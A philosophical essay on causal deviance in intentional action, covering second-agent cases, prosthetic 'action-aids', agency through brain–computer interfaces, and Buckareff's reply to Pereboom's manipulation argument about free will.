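Aguilar grants Bishop's general approach, which treats an agent as a system that controls behaviour through various mechanisms, but argues that on this approach the feedback condition doesn't do what Bishop wants.

He first supposes that the neurophysiologist has a further connection to the patient's brain and uses it to send her whatever information he receives about the position of her arm, so that both of them have it. Bishop could deny that a second person can return feedback to the first, but he has already accepted that the assistant can connect her brain to her muscles. If a person can serve as a link from brain to muscles, it would be strange if a person couldn't also serve as a link back to the brain. Pointing to the words "if to anyone's" doesn't help either, because the feedback does reach her and the condition is met. Yet the neurophysiologist still seems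 to be the one who moves her arm.

Aguilar describes the result as a larger agential system with two people as its parts. The neurophysiologist could then be either an intruder in the patient's system or a component of a larger one, and the feedback condition doesn't determine which. Yashin holds that whether deviance is present in cases involving brain–computer interfaces also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system that enables the action.

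I am less sure of the verdict on this case than Aguilar is. Suppose that while her hand is moving towards the glass, the patient learns that it is about to brush against a hot kettle. She changes her mind, the neurophysiologist sees this, and he steers her hand around the kettle. She now has something very like guidance, since she can follow the movement and correct it as it happens. One might reasonably say that relaying the feedback has made her an agent again, as Bishop's definition implies. If she still isn't acting, then missing feedback was not the reason she failed to act in the original case.

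Aguilar's next objection doesn't need a second agent. Feedback can come from outside the body, as when we watch our own hands, and what we see can be false. In an experiment by Nielsen, people mistook another person's hand for their own. Aguilar imagines someone who tries to control her movements using visual information from an arrangement of mirrors and false images. Her body moves as she intends, but only by luck. Her intention still causes the movement through a sensitive mechanism, and the feedback goes only to her, so she meets all of Bishop's conditions.

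If the match in this case is wholly accidental, it is hard to see how the mechanism could also be sensitive. The case may be consistent if the intention launches the movement in a sensitive way and only the later corrections depend on luck. With that detail added, the objection works against the definition as Bishop wrote it.

Bishop could reply that the feedback has to come from the movement itself. Aguilar points out that this requirement isn't in the definition and that it raises the problem of causal deviance again, this time for perception and knowledge. Suppose the patient's elbow knocks a projector, which then happens to show an arm in exactly the position hers is in. The movement has caused the image, but only by a fluke, so the image doesn't give her information about her arm. To exclude such cases, we would need to say what it is for a movement to cause a perception in the right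 way.

Aguilar's last point is about the patient's intention. Reaching for a glass takes time, and the intention has to start the movement and then help to regulate it. Bishop therefore has to explain either how a single intention persists and responds to incoming information, or how a series of intentions works together. Aguilar thinks a single intention is more plausible, and reports that Bishop acknowledged in personal communications that this part of his account still needed work.

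This gap in the theory is not a counterexample, but it matters in second-agent cases. Suppose the patient loses interest in the water after the neurophysiologist reads her intention, and he completes the movement anyway. Her intention caused the movement but no longer exists when her fingers close around the glass. Unless Bishop's definition requires the intention to last, it doesn't clearly settle whether she is still acting at that point.

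### The helper who has promised to match

Bishop also wrote that it is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist" how the patient's body moves, even if he adopts a general policy of matching her intentions. This point may get closer to what bothers people about the case.

Suppose the other person has pledged to match the patient's intentions and always keeps his word. The patient can then rely on her arm. But he keeps the pledge by deciding each time to do what she intends, and he could decide otherwise. She is like a passenger whose chauffeur always takes her where she wants to go but is still the one driving.

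Bishop's worry is therefore not that the arrangement is unreliable. Magill uses an example of Peacocke's to show that unreliability alone wouldn't prevent someone from acting intentionally. A person's nerve signals might stay unscrambled only because a certain substance happens to be in his brain that day. He can't count on the substance being there, but when it is, he acts intentionally. If so, it is hard to see how a helper's unreliability alone could destroy the patient's agency.

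This makes the pledged helper a problem for philosophers who explain deviance by reliability. Shepherd tests a pathway across a range of circumstances that has to start from the agent's actual situation, which here includes a helper who keeps his promises. A patient whose helper hardly ever fails her seems to pass that test. Shepherd also denies that the particular mechanisms that produce non-deviant behaviour are special, so it would be awkward for him to object that this pathway runs through a person. He apparently has to accept that the patient controls her arm or add a condition about other agents.

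Bishop's thought has its own difficulty, because the assistant also has a choice and could drop the wires at any moment. Magill notes that the assistant might refuse to hold them on moral grounds, to prevent something the patient was about to do. If the power to stop her were enough to pre-empt her control, the assistant would pre-empt it too, but Bishop says he doesn't.

The assistant can decide only whether she moves, while the neurophysiologist can also decide how. If she intends to reach for the water, the assistant can't make her scratch her nose instead. The neurophysiologist can, and when her hand goes to the glass, it is because he chose that movement over the others he could have produced.

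Suppose the neurophysiologist has been hypnotised so that whenever he reads one of the agent's intentions, he at once forms the intention to carry it out and cannot help doing so. How her body moves is then no longer up to him in any ordinary sense. Peacocke's ban still excludes the case, because the causal chain still runs through another person's intentions. Bishop's reason for excluding it no longer applies, because the neurophysiologist now functions as something like an elaborate nerve. Whether the other person's discretion matters, or only the presence of their intention, makes a large difference to Buckareff's claim about fail-safe devices, since a simple device has neither.

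The pledge also affects who is responsible. Suppose the patient intends to slap a visitor, and the neurophysiologist keeps his word and moves her arm. He is responsible for the slap, since he knew what he was doing and could have refused. She may share the responsibility even if the slap was not her action. If she asked him for the pledge, knowing the sort of thing she was likely to intend, she made that arrangement on purpose. If he began matching her intentions without telling her, her share is smaller, and perhaps there is none, because she only intended to slap someone.

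### Whether the patient might act after all

There are a few arguments that the neurophysiologist's patient does act. Magill describes how one might "tough it out" and say that she acts when the intervener brings about only what would have happened anyway. Perhaps such an intervener has just turned himself into a rather pointless prosthetic device. If a patient can act with an artificial nerve whose purpose is to carry out her intentions, then arguably she can also act with the help of a neuroscientist who has the same purpose.

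Magill doesn't accept this in the end. Aguilar mentions a similar option: the movement fits the patient's intention in the relevant way and is her intentional action, even though it is produced through another person's intentional action. He sets this option aside because strong intuitions count against it.

The option is stronger than that brief dismissal suggests. It removes the puzzle about the assistant, because both patients would be acting, and the causal theorist would need neither the ban nor the feedback condition. It also doesn't require anyone to perform another person's action. The neurophysiologist would be stimulating the patient's nerves while the patient reached for the glass, and both could be acting intentionally.

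Suppose the neurophysiologist reads the patient's intention to reach for a glass of water, wonders whether she should drink before her operation, telephones a colleague, and decides after ten minutes to let her have it. By then she may have been wondering for some time why her arm isn't moving. When it finally moves, it seems wrong to say that *she* has reached for the glass, even if she still intends to. It is much easier to believe that she reaches for it if the helper responds within a fraction of a second, out of long habit and without considering the matter.

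If that is right, the intuition against the patient's agency varies in strength across the cases that Peacocke's ban excludes, and it seems to grow stronger the more the other person decides. Magill's term "quasi-acting" may be useful for the cases in between. He applies it to an imagined case in which an intervener makes a person's Will respond to a desire that her own habits would have led it to ignore. The resulting behaviour is cut off from her character, yet it responds in a way to what she wants and may feel to her just like acting.

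## When a prosthesis or brain–computer interface carries out the intention

A neurophysiologist who moves a patient's arm has to decide to do so, while a machine doing the same job would make no decisions. If his decisions are what prevent the patient from acting, she should be able to act when a machine replaces him. Pears (1975), in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what people intend about the inner workings of their bodies.

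### Specific and general intentions

When a woman clenches her left fist, an impulse travels down the motor nerve to her hand, and in a sense she sends it. But she doesn't normally aim at that particular impulse. Pears says she has a *specific intention* to clench her fist and, if she knows roughly how nerves work, a *general intention* to send whatever impulse will produce the clench. He compares her to someone buying matches from a vending machine, who intends to get the matches and leaves it to the hidden mechanism to deliver them. By contrast, a maintenance man who opens the machine to look for a fault intends each movement of the mechanism.

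Nobody can act on a general intention alone, because a general intention, such as to do "whatever will produce the clench", refers to something the agent specifically intends. If basic actions require a specific intention, they needn't be bodily movements. An experienced typist may type an S and be unable to say which finger she used. She specifically intended to type the S, but had only a general intention to make whatever finger movement would type it. With practice, typing the S has become a basic action for her, even though it involves a typewriter.

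A basic action can also occur further inside the body than a limb movement. Pears imagines a child born with all his motor nerves severed outside the cortex. A therapist connects the broken ends to dials and gives each type of impulse a letter. When she calls out a letter, the child sends that impulse and watches the dial move. He might still think of moving the dials as what he does, so Pears adds that the therapist connects the dials for only brief periods each day, and that the child keeps sending impulses when they are disconnected. Sending the impulse then seems to be his basic action. Pears thinks that if surgeons later repaired the child's nerves, he would at first regard his limbs as a set of tools.

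The examples of the typist and the child suggest that whether an action is basic depends on what the person has learned to do directly, so the presence of a machine doesn't settle the question.

### The action-aid

Pears next asks which routes from the brain to the limb leave a movement intentional. A gunman is about to squeeze the trigger, unaware that an accident has severed the nerve to his finger. The impulse from his brain happens to attract a flash of lightning, which induces a current in the nerve beyond the break, and his finger moves as he intended. Pears sees a strong case for denying that the gunman moved it intentionally, because the route was entirely unreliable.

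But success doesn't have to be likely. Like the woman recovering from a stroke, someone whose motor nerves are almost gone acts intentionally on the few occasions when she manages to clench her hand. Pears therefore requires the steps to belong only to a reliable *type* of sequence. He thinks this condition is still not enough, because it doesn't exclude a physiologist who reliably reproduces a patient's impulses beyond the break, much as Peacocke's neurophysiologist does.

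But if a prosthetic device bridged the same gap, Pears would count the movement as the patient's basic intentional action. He calls such a device an "action-aid", by analogy with a hearing aid. An action-aid has to be "in some sense, part of himself and operated by himself alone". The physiologist's apparatus doesn't qualify, because it is not regularly attached to the patient's body and works only if the physiologist acts.

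The point about attachment seems weak. A patient could take her prosthesis off every night, or borrow one for an afternoon, and still act with it while wearing it. If a physiologist sent his impulses through a receiver permanently implanted in her, it's hard to see how the implant would make the movements hers. The remaining requirement is that the agent operate the device alone. Taken literally, this would exclude Bishop's patient, whose assistant holds the broken wires together. A more plausible version is that nobody else may choose which movement the device produces.

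Something close to an action-aid now exists. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Galvez, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a man with a spinal cord injury whose implants record signals from his cortex and use them to adjust electrical stimulation of the spinal cord below the injury. This "digital bridge" let him stand, walk and climb stairs, and it remained reliable over a year that included unsupervised use at home. He reported natural control over his legs. This is one person's report, but we would need a strong argument to deny that he climbed the stairs himself.

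### From brain activity to movement

The brain–spine interface is one kind of brain–computer interface, a system that turns brain activity into commands for a device. Such systems generally work in five steps:

1. *Recording.* Electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull pick up the brain's electrical activity. Scalp recording is called electroencephalography, or EEG.
2. *Decoding.* A computer filters the signal and looks for patterns that it has associated with particular commands, usually from earlier sessions with the same user.
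3. *Command.* The computer sends the matching instruction to a cursor, a robotic arm or a stimulator.
4. *Effect.* The cursor, arm or leg moves.
5. *Feedback.* The user sees the result, or in some systems feels it, and can adjust the next command.

Users produce the brain activity in different ways. Many imagine moving part of their body. For example, a user might imagine closing their hand to make a robotic hand close. Others concentrate on one of several symbols on a screen, and the system detects which one. The systems also differ in how much control they leave to the user. A wheelchair might need a command for every turn, or it might take the single command "kitchen" and steer itself there.

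### Whether using an interface can be a basic action

If a man has to imagine closing his hand to make a robotic hand close, he does one thing by doing another. His basic action is the imagining, and the closing of the robotic hand is a further result. An error in the computer would then be a case of consequential deviance, like the stampede of the wild pigs. He would still have done the imagining intentionally.

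Yashin argues that practice can remove the intermediate step, much as it did for Pears's typist. A user might eventually move a cursor as directly as she once moved her hand, without a separate intention to give the computer a command. This requires the system to accept commands at any moment, not only at set times. If she then acts at all, moving the cursor is her basic action, and a fault in the computer could mean that she has done nothing intentionally.

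Yashin's evidence is what users have said. A paralysed woman with electrodes in her motor cortex reported controlling a robotic arm "automatically". The first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink said that he simply thought about where he wanted the cursor to go. Yet *From Thought to Action* (2025) describes the same man as moving the cursor by thinking about moving his *hand*. The action is basic on the first description but not on the second. Both may be accurate for different stages of his training, or he may be unable to tell which is right, just as the typist can't say which finger she used. Yashin admits that such reports have limited reliability, but leaves it to critics to show that direct control is impossible. That seems to favour his own side too much, although his argument requires only that direct control be possible.

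Users tend to feel that they are the ones acting. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had taken part in interface studies. The eight who had managed to operate an interface all felt that they were the agent while using it. One of them, Walter, estimated that the system carried out his command about 95 per cent of the time, and he regarded himself as the active one even when it did something else. He was cross with himself about wrong commands because he assumed he hadn't concentrated properly. Karl, by contrast, felt less responsible for results that came from a system error. *Consent in flux* (2026) quotes another interviewee, Nicole, as saying that on about the second day of training the robotic arm "became my arm".

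In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), by contrast, all seven people who tried a consumer EEG headset reported only partial or low control, and one wondered whether the computer had sometimes acted in his place. The difference is not surprising, because the headset was much simpler than Nicole's implant.

Even unanimous reports wouldn't prove that the users were acting. In another version of Pears's story, the lightning is unrelated to the gunman's impulse and merely strikes at the right moment. The gunman would sincerely but wrongly claim to know that he had moved his finger.

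Buller (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action*, argues that what people do through current interfaces is not intentional physical action. His reasons are that the person's intention is not the proximate cause of the behaviour, that the behaviour is not reliable or sensitive enough, and that it does not depend on the intention in the right way. He also considers the view that acting begins with trying, so that imagining a movement might count as trying to make it. He doubts that it does, partly because current interfaces are so limited and give the user so little sensory feedback.

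The point about proximate causes counts against ordinary movements too, as a strict demand for immediacy did. Buller's other points depend on the technology, which has improved since he wrote. According to *From Thought to Action*, an implant turned one man's attempted speech into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* (2026) describes a system that stimulates the spinal cord on both sides of an injury, restoring voluntary leg movement and some sense of the leg's position. Pears's patient with the failing nerves shows that a low success rate needn't count against the successes. Buller may be right about particular systems, but he hasn't shown that having a computer in the link is enough to prevent action.

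### The lucky blink

Yashin's own examples concern successes that come about in the wrong way. He imagines an interface that combines eye tracking with EEG. When the user looks at an icon, one pattern of brain activity selects it for moving and another deletes it. To move an image into a folder, she looks at the image, selects it with the first pattern and drags it with her gaze.

This interface is good but not perfect, and this time it would have missed her intention to select the image. But she happens to blink, and the blink distorts the EEG recording in a way that makes the computer register the right command. If she hadn't intended to select the image, nothing would have happened, so her intention was one of the causes. Still, Yashin holds that she didn't control the selection. If selecting is a basic action for her, this is basic deviance that takes place partly in a computer.

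He uses the case to test the standard accounts of the link between intention and movement. He argues that the case isn't excluded by requiring that her intention to act now be the immediate cause, because that intention did set off the process in the computer. He thinks sensitivity and continuous guidance are the wrong requirements for an interface that offers only two commands and carries out each one all at once. Appealing to an evolutionary function doesn't help, because engineers designed the machine. He concludes that reliability accounts do best, because we can use them to treat the user and the interface as one system and ask how it normally works.

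Yashin gives up on sensitivity too quickly. An interface with two commands can't respond to small differences in what the user intends, but it can respond to the difference between intending to select an image and intending to delete it. Given the same blink, would she have deleted the image if she had intended to? If the distorted recording would have come out as "select" either way, the case fails even this coarse test of sensitivity. Yashin tells us only what would have happened if she had not intended to select the image.

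This gap also matters for the reply that the blink was merely a helpful background condition. Yashin answers that a blink *caused* by the user's intention would make the route deviant, and that an accidental blink gives her no more control. But background conditions are often accidental, like the substance in Peacocke's example that happens to keep a man's nerve signals unscrambled. The blink resembles that substance if it strengthened a faint signal from her intention. Only if it replaced that signal with a pattern that happened to look like "select", and so resembles the lightning, is it clear that she hasn't selected the image.

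In the published referee reports on Yashin's paper, one referee complained that an earlier version of this case was underdescribed. The referee also objected to the paper's emphasis on reliability, raising the familiar problem of a climber whose horror *always* makes him let go. In response, Yashin revised the case to make it clear that the intention is among the causes. But he kept his preference for reliability, and the climber remains a problem for it.

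### Two interfaces with equal success rates

In the blink case, something happens in the user's body. Yashin then moves the whole accident into the machine and compares two interfaces that work equally well overall. One has an imperfect decoder. The other has an excellent decoder, but its designer has added a module that sometimes switches the user's command to the opposite one. This randomizing module is itself imperfect and occasionally fails to make a switch that it should have made. Each interface correctly selects an image as follows:

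| | Imperfect decoder | Randomizing module |
|---|---|---|
| User intends | select | select |
| Decoding | an error would lose the command | correct: select |
| Next event | another error happens to cancel the first | the module starts to switch to "delete" but fails |
| Result | select | select |
| Yashin's verdict | deviant | the user acts |

The user couldn't tell these two events apart. In both, the interface carries out her intention because something in the machine went wrong. Yet Yashin thinks only the imperfect decoder produces a deviant chain. When the randomizing module fails, her command goes through as it would have without the module, and he finds it odd to treat a deliberately added fault as part of normal functioning. He mentions a similar case of Brand's, in which Richard, an injured man, has an implant that lets him clap, but a randomizer in it sometimes blocks the signal.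 Brand cautiously holds that when Richard does clap, the clapping is his own action.

Yashin concludes that the verdict depends on where we draw the boundary of the system that enables the action. The cancelling errors occur inside that system, whereas the randomizing module is an outside disturbance. He thinks bodily movements don't raise this question, because the system's boundary is the body's own. But the man with the brain–spine interface moves his own legs through a computer, so the question can arise for bodily movements too.

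The referee found an earlier version of this conclusion "underwhelming", since whether a causal chain is deviant *always* depends on how it produces the behaviour. Yashin makes the more specific claim that someone could know every event in the machine and still have to decide which components belong to the acting system.

It is less clear that the boundary explains the two verdicts, because each verdict stays the same when what lies inside the boundary changes. Suppose the manufacturer builds the randomizing module into the main circuit board and sells them as a single interface with a known error rate. When the module fails to make a switch, the user's command still passes through intact, and she still seems to have selected the image. Now suppose that interference from a neighbour's radio, instead of a second computing error, restores the lost command. The accident now happens outside the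 interface, but her success is just as lucky.

The difference seems to be whether the command continues to depend on what she intends at each step. With the imperfect decoder, that dependence is lost and an accident then supplies the right command, whereas with the failed switch it is never lost. This also explains why ordinary error correction is harmless. A program that repairs a damaged signal from an undamaged copy recovers what the user intended rather than matching it by chance.

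The system's boundary still matters to a philosopher who relies on success rates. The route from intention to result often fails if the randomizing module counts as part of the system, but hardly ever fails if it doesn't. Yashin is right that reliability accounts need a way to decide what to include in the system, though he doesn't claim to have provided one.

### The arm that throws the water

An interface can also produce a movement that nobody intended. In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller imagines Paul, who controls his prosthetic arms through an interface. At a dull faculty meeting, Paul finds himself vividly picturing throwing his glass of water in a colleague's face. He doesn't intend to do it, and he isn't even imagining it on purpose. But picturing a movement and intending one can involve very similar brain activity. The interface registers a command,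 and the arm throws the water.

This is a mismatch rather than causal deviance, because Paul had no intention for the throw to fulfil. He did not intentionally throw water at anyone, and Miller argues that he isn't to blame for it either. The risk of a mismatch is presumably greater with interfaces that use imagined movements as commands, because people also imagine movements idly.

Miller's next case is closer to the climber's. Barry, who also has prosthetic arms, is standing on top of a skyscraper with his business rival, Gary. He forms a plan to push Gary off later. The interface registers this as an intention to push him now, and the arms push Gary to his death. Barry intended to push Gary, and his intention caused the arms to do just that. But he had not decided to do it at that moment, and he would soon have thought better of it. Miller calls the connection causally deviant and says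 the movement is hardly an action.

Barry may nevertheless deserve some blame. He had learned in training that an interface can respond to a plan for later as if it were an intention to act now, so Gary's death was a foreseeable result of forming the plan. Miller compares him to a driver who knows that his steering is faulty. Miller also finds it troubling that a man with ordinary arms could form the same plan, abandon it a moment later and not be responsible for anyone's death.

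### What makes a device part of the agent

Pears said that an action-aid must be part of the agent "in some sense", and these cases help to specify the sense. The device must respond to an intention to act *now*, not to a daydream or a plan. At every stage from the recording to the movement, what it does must depend on what the user intends, at least as finely as its range of commands allows. Nobody else may choose the movement for her. She must also be able to correct or stop the movement if it lasts long enough, at least for its details to be her doing. For example, a woman who selects "kitchen" and lets her wheelchair find the way goes to the kitchen intentionally, but steering around the table isn't her doing.

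The device does not have to be inside her body or permanently attached to it, and it does not have to succeed most of the time. If a prosthesis meets these conditions on one try in ten, she still performs an action on that try.

A device can undermine intentional action even when nobody wants it to. Suppose the user of a brain–computer interface means to select an image, and an imperfect decoder selects it only because one error happened to cancel another. She didn't select the image intentionally, even though she and the engineers who built the decoder wanted it to carry out her intentions and nobody tampered with it.

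## The fail-safe device and the argument from its designer's intention

An imperfect decoder can keep the user of a brain–computer interface from acting intentionally, but only by accident. Buckareff imagines a device that has this effect when it works as its designer intended. A nefarious neurosurgeon implants a fail-safe in a person's brain and programs it to execute her intentions when they align with his. The device is not an agent, since it has no desires and makes no decisions. Buckareff nevertheless holds that if it intervenes between her intention and her movement, she doesn't act intentionally, because it is "implementing the intentions of its designer by proxy".

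Suppose the surgeon wants an elderly patient to sign a new will, and the patient has come to want this too, for her own reasons. When she forms the intention to sign, the device detects it and sends the impulses that move her hand, which writes her name just as she meant it to. The surgeon may be asleep at the time, or may have forgotten the scheme. On Buckareff's view, the patient hasn't signed the will intentionally, even though nobody made any choice after she formed her intention and before the signature was finished.

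### The argument step by step

Buckareff gives the device one paragraph in a paper about free will, and he leaves part of the argument unstated. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. If a second agent takes over control of the process that leads from a person's intention to its fulfilment, the person does not act intentionally in fulfilling it.
2. The fail-safe device intervenes in that process.
3. In intervening, the device implements its designer's intentions by proxy.
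4. When a device implements a second agent's intentions by proxy in this way, that agent takes over control of the process, just as if he had intervened in person.
5. Therefore, the person does not act intentionally.

Premise 2 is part of the story. Buckareff supports premise 1 by pointing to the widespread agreement about pre-emptive interventions, and later with a theory of agency. He offers premise 3 as the reason for his verdict without arguing for it, presumably because he thinks it follows from his description of the device. Premise 4 doesn't appear in the passage, but the argument needs it, because the fact that a device carries out somebody's wishes doesn't by itself imply anything about who controls the patient's hand.

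Premise 4 has some plausibility. A man who sets his thermostat to 19 degrees and goes to bed controls the temperature of his house all night, although he is asleep and the thermostat turns the heating on and off. So control by proxy is possible, and it can continue when the controller is no longer paying attention. But nobody else was regulating the temperature, whereas the patient's hand moves only because she intended it to. We would still need to know why the surgeon's contribution should displace hers.

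### Powers that belong to the agent

Premise 1 relies on a theory of causal powers, such as salt's power to dissolve in water and water's power to dissolve salt. Buckareff assumes that a causal process consists of such powers working together towards an outcome, and that the kind of process depends on which objects and powers take part. In his example, someone gives a poisoning victim an antidote that masks the poison's lethal power, and the process changes from a poisoning to the neutralising of a poison.

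An exercise of intentional agency is, for Buckareff, a process that meets two conditions:

- *Endogenous initiation.* The process begins when the agent acquires an intention from within, in response to reasons and not by accident.
- *Endogenous guidance.* The agent guides the process until she has carried out the intention, by continuing to use her own capacity to respond to her reasons and her surroundings.

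The patient with the fail-safe meets the first condition, because she came to want the new will by herself. Buckareff must say she fails the second. He holds that when the powers of another agent enter the process, it becomes a different kind of process and is no longer an exercise of her agency. He adds that this is *particularly* so if she isn't knowingly cooperating with the other agent, which presumably allows an exception for people who ask for help.

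He says he will not defend this theory. Readers who dislike its metaphysics may substitute another that gives them a principled way to tell exercises of agency from other processes. Premise 1 therefore rests on intuitions about cases like the neurophysiologist's, and on a theory that explains those intuitions if it is true.

The poison example is a poor analogy for the fail-safe because the antidote changes the outcome, whereas the device doesn't. Buckareff's second example, neutralising hydrochloric acid with either sodium bicarbonate or sodium hydroxide, fits better. He counts these as different types of process that share a goal, but both are neutralisations. New powers can change the type of a process without removing it from the broader kind. A man who walks with a stick, for example, adds the stick's powers to the process but is still walking. Signing by way of an implant might likewise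 differ from ordinary signing and still be an exercise of agency.

Buckareff therefore needs the added powers to be *alien* to the agent in a way that a stick's powers are not. In the neurophysiologist's case, the powers are alien because they belong to another agent. The fail-safe isn't another agent, so anything alien about it has to come from the surgeon, which is why Buckareff needs the idea of a proxy.

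### From a movement to a decision

The paper's main subject is a dispute about free will. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, describes the manipulation argument as the most powerful contemporary objection to this view. Pereboom's version starts from the case of Professor Plum and the button, and compares it with three others in which Plum also murders Ms. White for selfish reasons:

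- *Case 1.* Neuroscientists press the button, and Plum decides to kill her. Without it he would not have done so.
- *Case 2.* Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they cannot control him directly.
- *Case 3.* Plum's family and community gave him the same disposition through rigorous training, when he was too young to prevent it.
- *Case 4.* Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

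In each case Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. For example, he identifies with his desire to kill White, and his reasoning would have led to a different decision if his reasons had been different enough. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no case differs relevantly from the next, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and compatibilism is false.

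Buckareff answers that the two cases differ fundamentally, because Plum decides to kill White in Case 4 but doesn't decide anything in Case 1. Many other replies also appeal to the manipulators. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss a class of replies based on the idea that being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. Buckareff makes the bolder claim that such subjection can remove the action itself.

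The bolder claim, that Plum never acted in Case 1, has an advantage in this debate. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, objects that replies to the "no difference" premise overlook the real danger, which is that a case like Plum's may by itself be a counterexample to the compatibilist's conditions. If Plum never acted, his case cannot be a counterexample, because conditions for acting freely apply only to people who act.

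Buckareff extends the case of a neurophysiologist who moves an arm to neuroscientists who influence a decision by treating deciding as a mental action with the same structure as a bodily one. A person who is unsure what to do forms an intention to make up his mind. He deliberates, then settles the question by a further effort, which leaves him with a new intention. As in bodily action, a path leads from an intention to its fulfilment, but here both ends are mental. Plum intends to make up his mind about White. The neuroscientists detect this, stimulate his brain so that selfish considerations weigh more with him, and so cause him to intend to kill her. The neurophysiologist likewise detects an intention and stimulates the patient's brain to determine how she will carry it out.

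This parallel depends on the order of events. Causal deviance concerns the route from an intention to its fulfilment, so Plum must already intend to make up his mind when the neuroscientists interfere. Buckareff tells the story that way, but Pereboom says only that they press the button just before Plum begins to deliberate. If they pressed it a moment earlier, before Plum had formed any intention about the matter, they would not be interfering with the execution of an intention. Plum would still deliberate in the same way, with the same strengthened desires, and reach the same result. It would be odd if he made a decision in one of these cases and not in the other.

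### Intentions that don't match

In the neurophysiologist's case, both people intend the same movement. In Plum's case, he intends only to make up his mind, whereas the neuroscientists intend that he will intend to kill White. A critic could therefore deny that the two cases are alike. Buckareff replies with an example in which Maria intends to donate to Oxfam. Mary, a neuroscientist, intends only that Maria donate to some famine relief organisation, and intervenes to make sure she does. The two intentions differ in content, but Buckareff still counts the case as one of causal deviance.

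The example suggests that an exact match is unnecessary, but it also raises a doubt about the verdict. Mary doesn't care which charity gets the money. If it goes to Oxfam because Maria meant to send it there, then Maria's intention determined which charity received it, which Mary's intention had left open. This makes it hard to believe that Maria did nothing intentionally. It is more plausible that she chose the charity while Mary made sure that there was a donation.

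The same goes for the fail-safe, whose designer's intentions need only "align" with the patient's. If the surgeon wanted the patient to sign this particular will, her intention adds little to his in explaining what she signs. But if he wanted only to keep her money from her nephew, many different wills would do that, and her intention explains nearly everything about what she signs.

### Who is in control

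A second objection is that the neuroscientists contribute to Plum's decision but do not control it. The neurophysiologist produces the whole movement, whereas the neuroscientists supply only part of the cause, and Plum does the reasoning. Buckareff replies that the outcome is still up to the neuroscientists. By manipulating Plum once he intends to make up his mind, they prevent him from forming any other intention, and what he ends up intending depends on their stimulation. Drawing on Rowland Stout, Buckareff says that the process is sensitive to the neuroscientists' intention and not to Plum's, so the agency in it is theirs.

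This answer relies largely on the fact that the neuroscientists *guarantee* the result. Elsewhere, however, Buckareff says that a guarantee is unnecessary. He would reach the same verdict on Plum if the intervention only made the decision more likely, because he thinks the problem is the presence of the neuroscientists' powers, not determinism. He has to say something like this, or Plum in Case 4 would lose his agency too. But if a guarantee isn't what removes Plum's control, we need another explanation of why a slight push from the neuroscientists would remove it. A push that raised the chance of murder from 50 to 55 per cent would seem to leave the decision mostly up to Plum.

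Pereboom himself denies that the button takes away Plum's agency. News that the home team has lost can make people more selfish for a while, and winning a prize can make them more generous, but they still act. A button with a similar effect should not take away agency either. Buckareff replies that a disappointed fan is responding to something in his surroundings and then guides his own deliberation. In the fan's case, no one has intervened intending to produce a particular decision and knowing that the intervention will produce it.

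This reply mentions two differences, and one can be present without the other. A treacherous friend might tell Plum the football result, knowing that the disappointment will tip him into murder and intending that it should. Another agent then intends and foresees the outcome, as in Case 1, yet Plum surely still decides to kill White. The friend influences him through his hearing and his own response to the news, both of which the neuroscientists bypass. If that is the relevant difference, Plum's agency depends on how the influence reaches him, and the manipulator's intention alone isn't enough to undermine it.

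### An earlier argument that Plum is no agent

In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010) had already argued, for a different reason, that Plum isn't an agent in Case 1. In Pereboom's original version, which she discusses, the neuroscientists directly produce each of Plum's states from moment to moment. Demetriou asks whether Plum's own states still cause the states that follow them. If they do, he regulates himself, and there is no obvious reason to excuse him. If the neuroscientists produce each state for reasons of their own, Plum's states don't cause one another and he is not an agent, even if the neuroscientists happen to give him exactly the states he would have had anyway.

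Demetriou argues that a program can break the same connections when the manipulators are absent, so she would agree with Buckareff that a device without a mind can undermine agency. But she explains this by what happens among Plum's own states, not by the designer's wishes.

Demetriou and Buckareff therefore probably disagree about the fail-safe. Demetriou allows that Plum could be a strange but causally integrated agent if his own states caused the neuroscientists to press the buttons they do. The patient's intention to sign the will causes the device to move her hand, and the device has no independent reasons that might have led it to do something else. By Demetriou's test, the device looks like an unusual part of the patient's own agency.

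Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, objects that the neuroscientists could control Plum without breaking these connections. After a first intervention, they could act as "causal enforcers", who monitor his brain and add only what his present state lacks to bring about the next one. His states would still help cause the ones that follow, just as hunger helps cause a person's decision to eat a cake even when he also needs to see it in the fridge before deciding. Matheson adds that sudden interruptions are common in ordinary life. A philosopher who hears his window smash is still an agent when his thoughts switch from philosophy to burglars.

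Pereboom responded to Demetriou differently. He rewrote Case 1 in 2014 so that the neuroscientists only strengthen a selfish tendency that Plum already has. Matheson regrets the change because a motivational poster might equally have led such a man to commit murder, which makes it less clear that the neuroscientists' pressing the button excuses him.

Buckareff's argument is about this milder version, which makes his task harder. Demetriou could say that the original Plum's mental states had stopped producing one another. In the new case, the strengthened desires seem to shape Plum's reasoning in the usual way. Buckareff therefore has to argue that Plum isn't the one deciding, even though most of the processes that produce the decision are Plum's own and are working.

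### The brain prosthesis

Buckareff accepts that some processes involving a device of this sort leave agency intact. Suppose Plum has damage to his dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and surgeons implant a reliable prosthesis that stands in for the damaged pathways. Whenever he is unsure what to do and intends to settle the question, it switches on and enables him to make up his mind. Buckareff says that Plum makes his own decisions with this implant. An opponent could then say that the neuroscientists in Case 1 are just another prosthesis.

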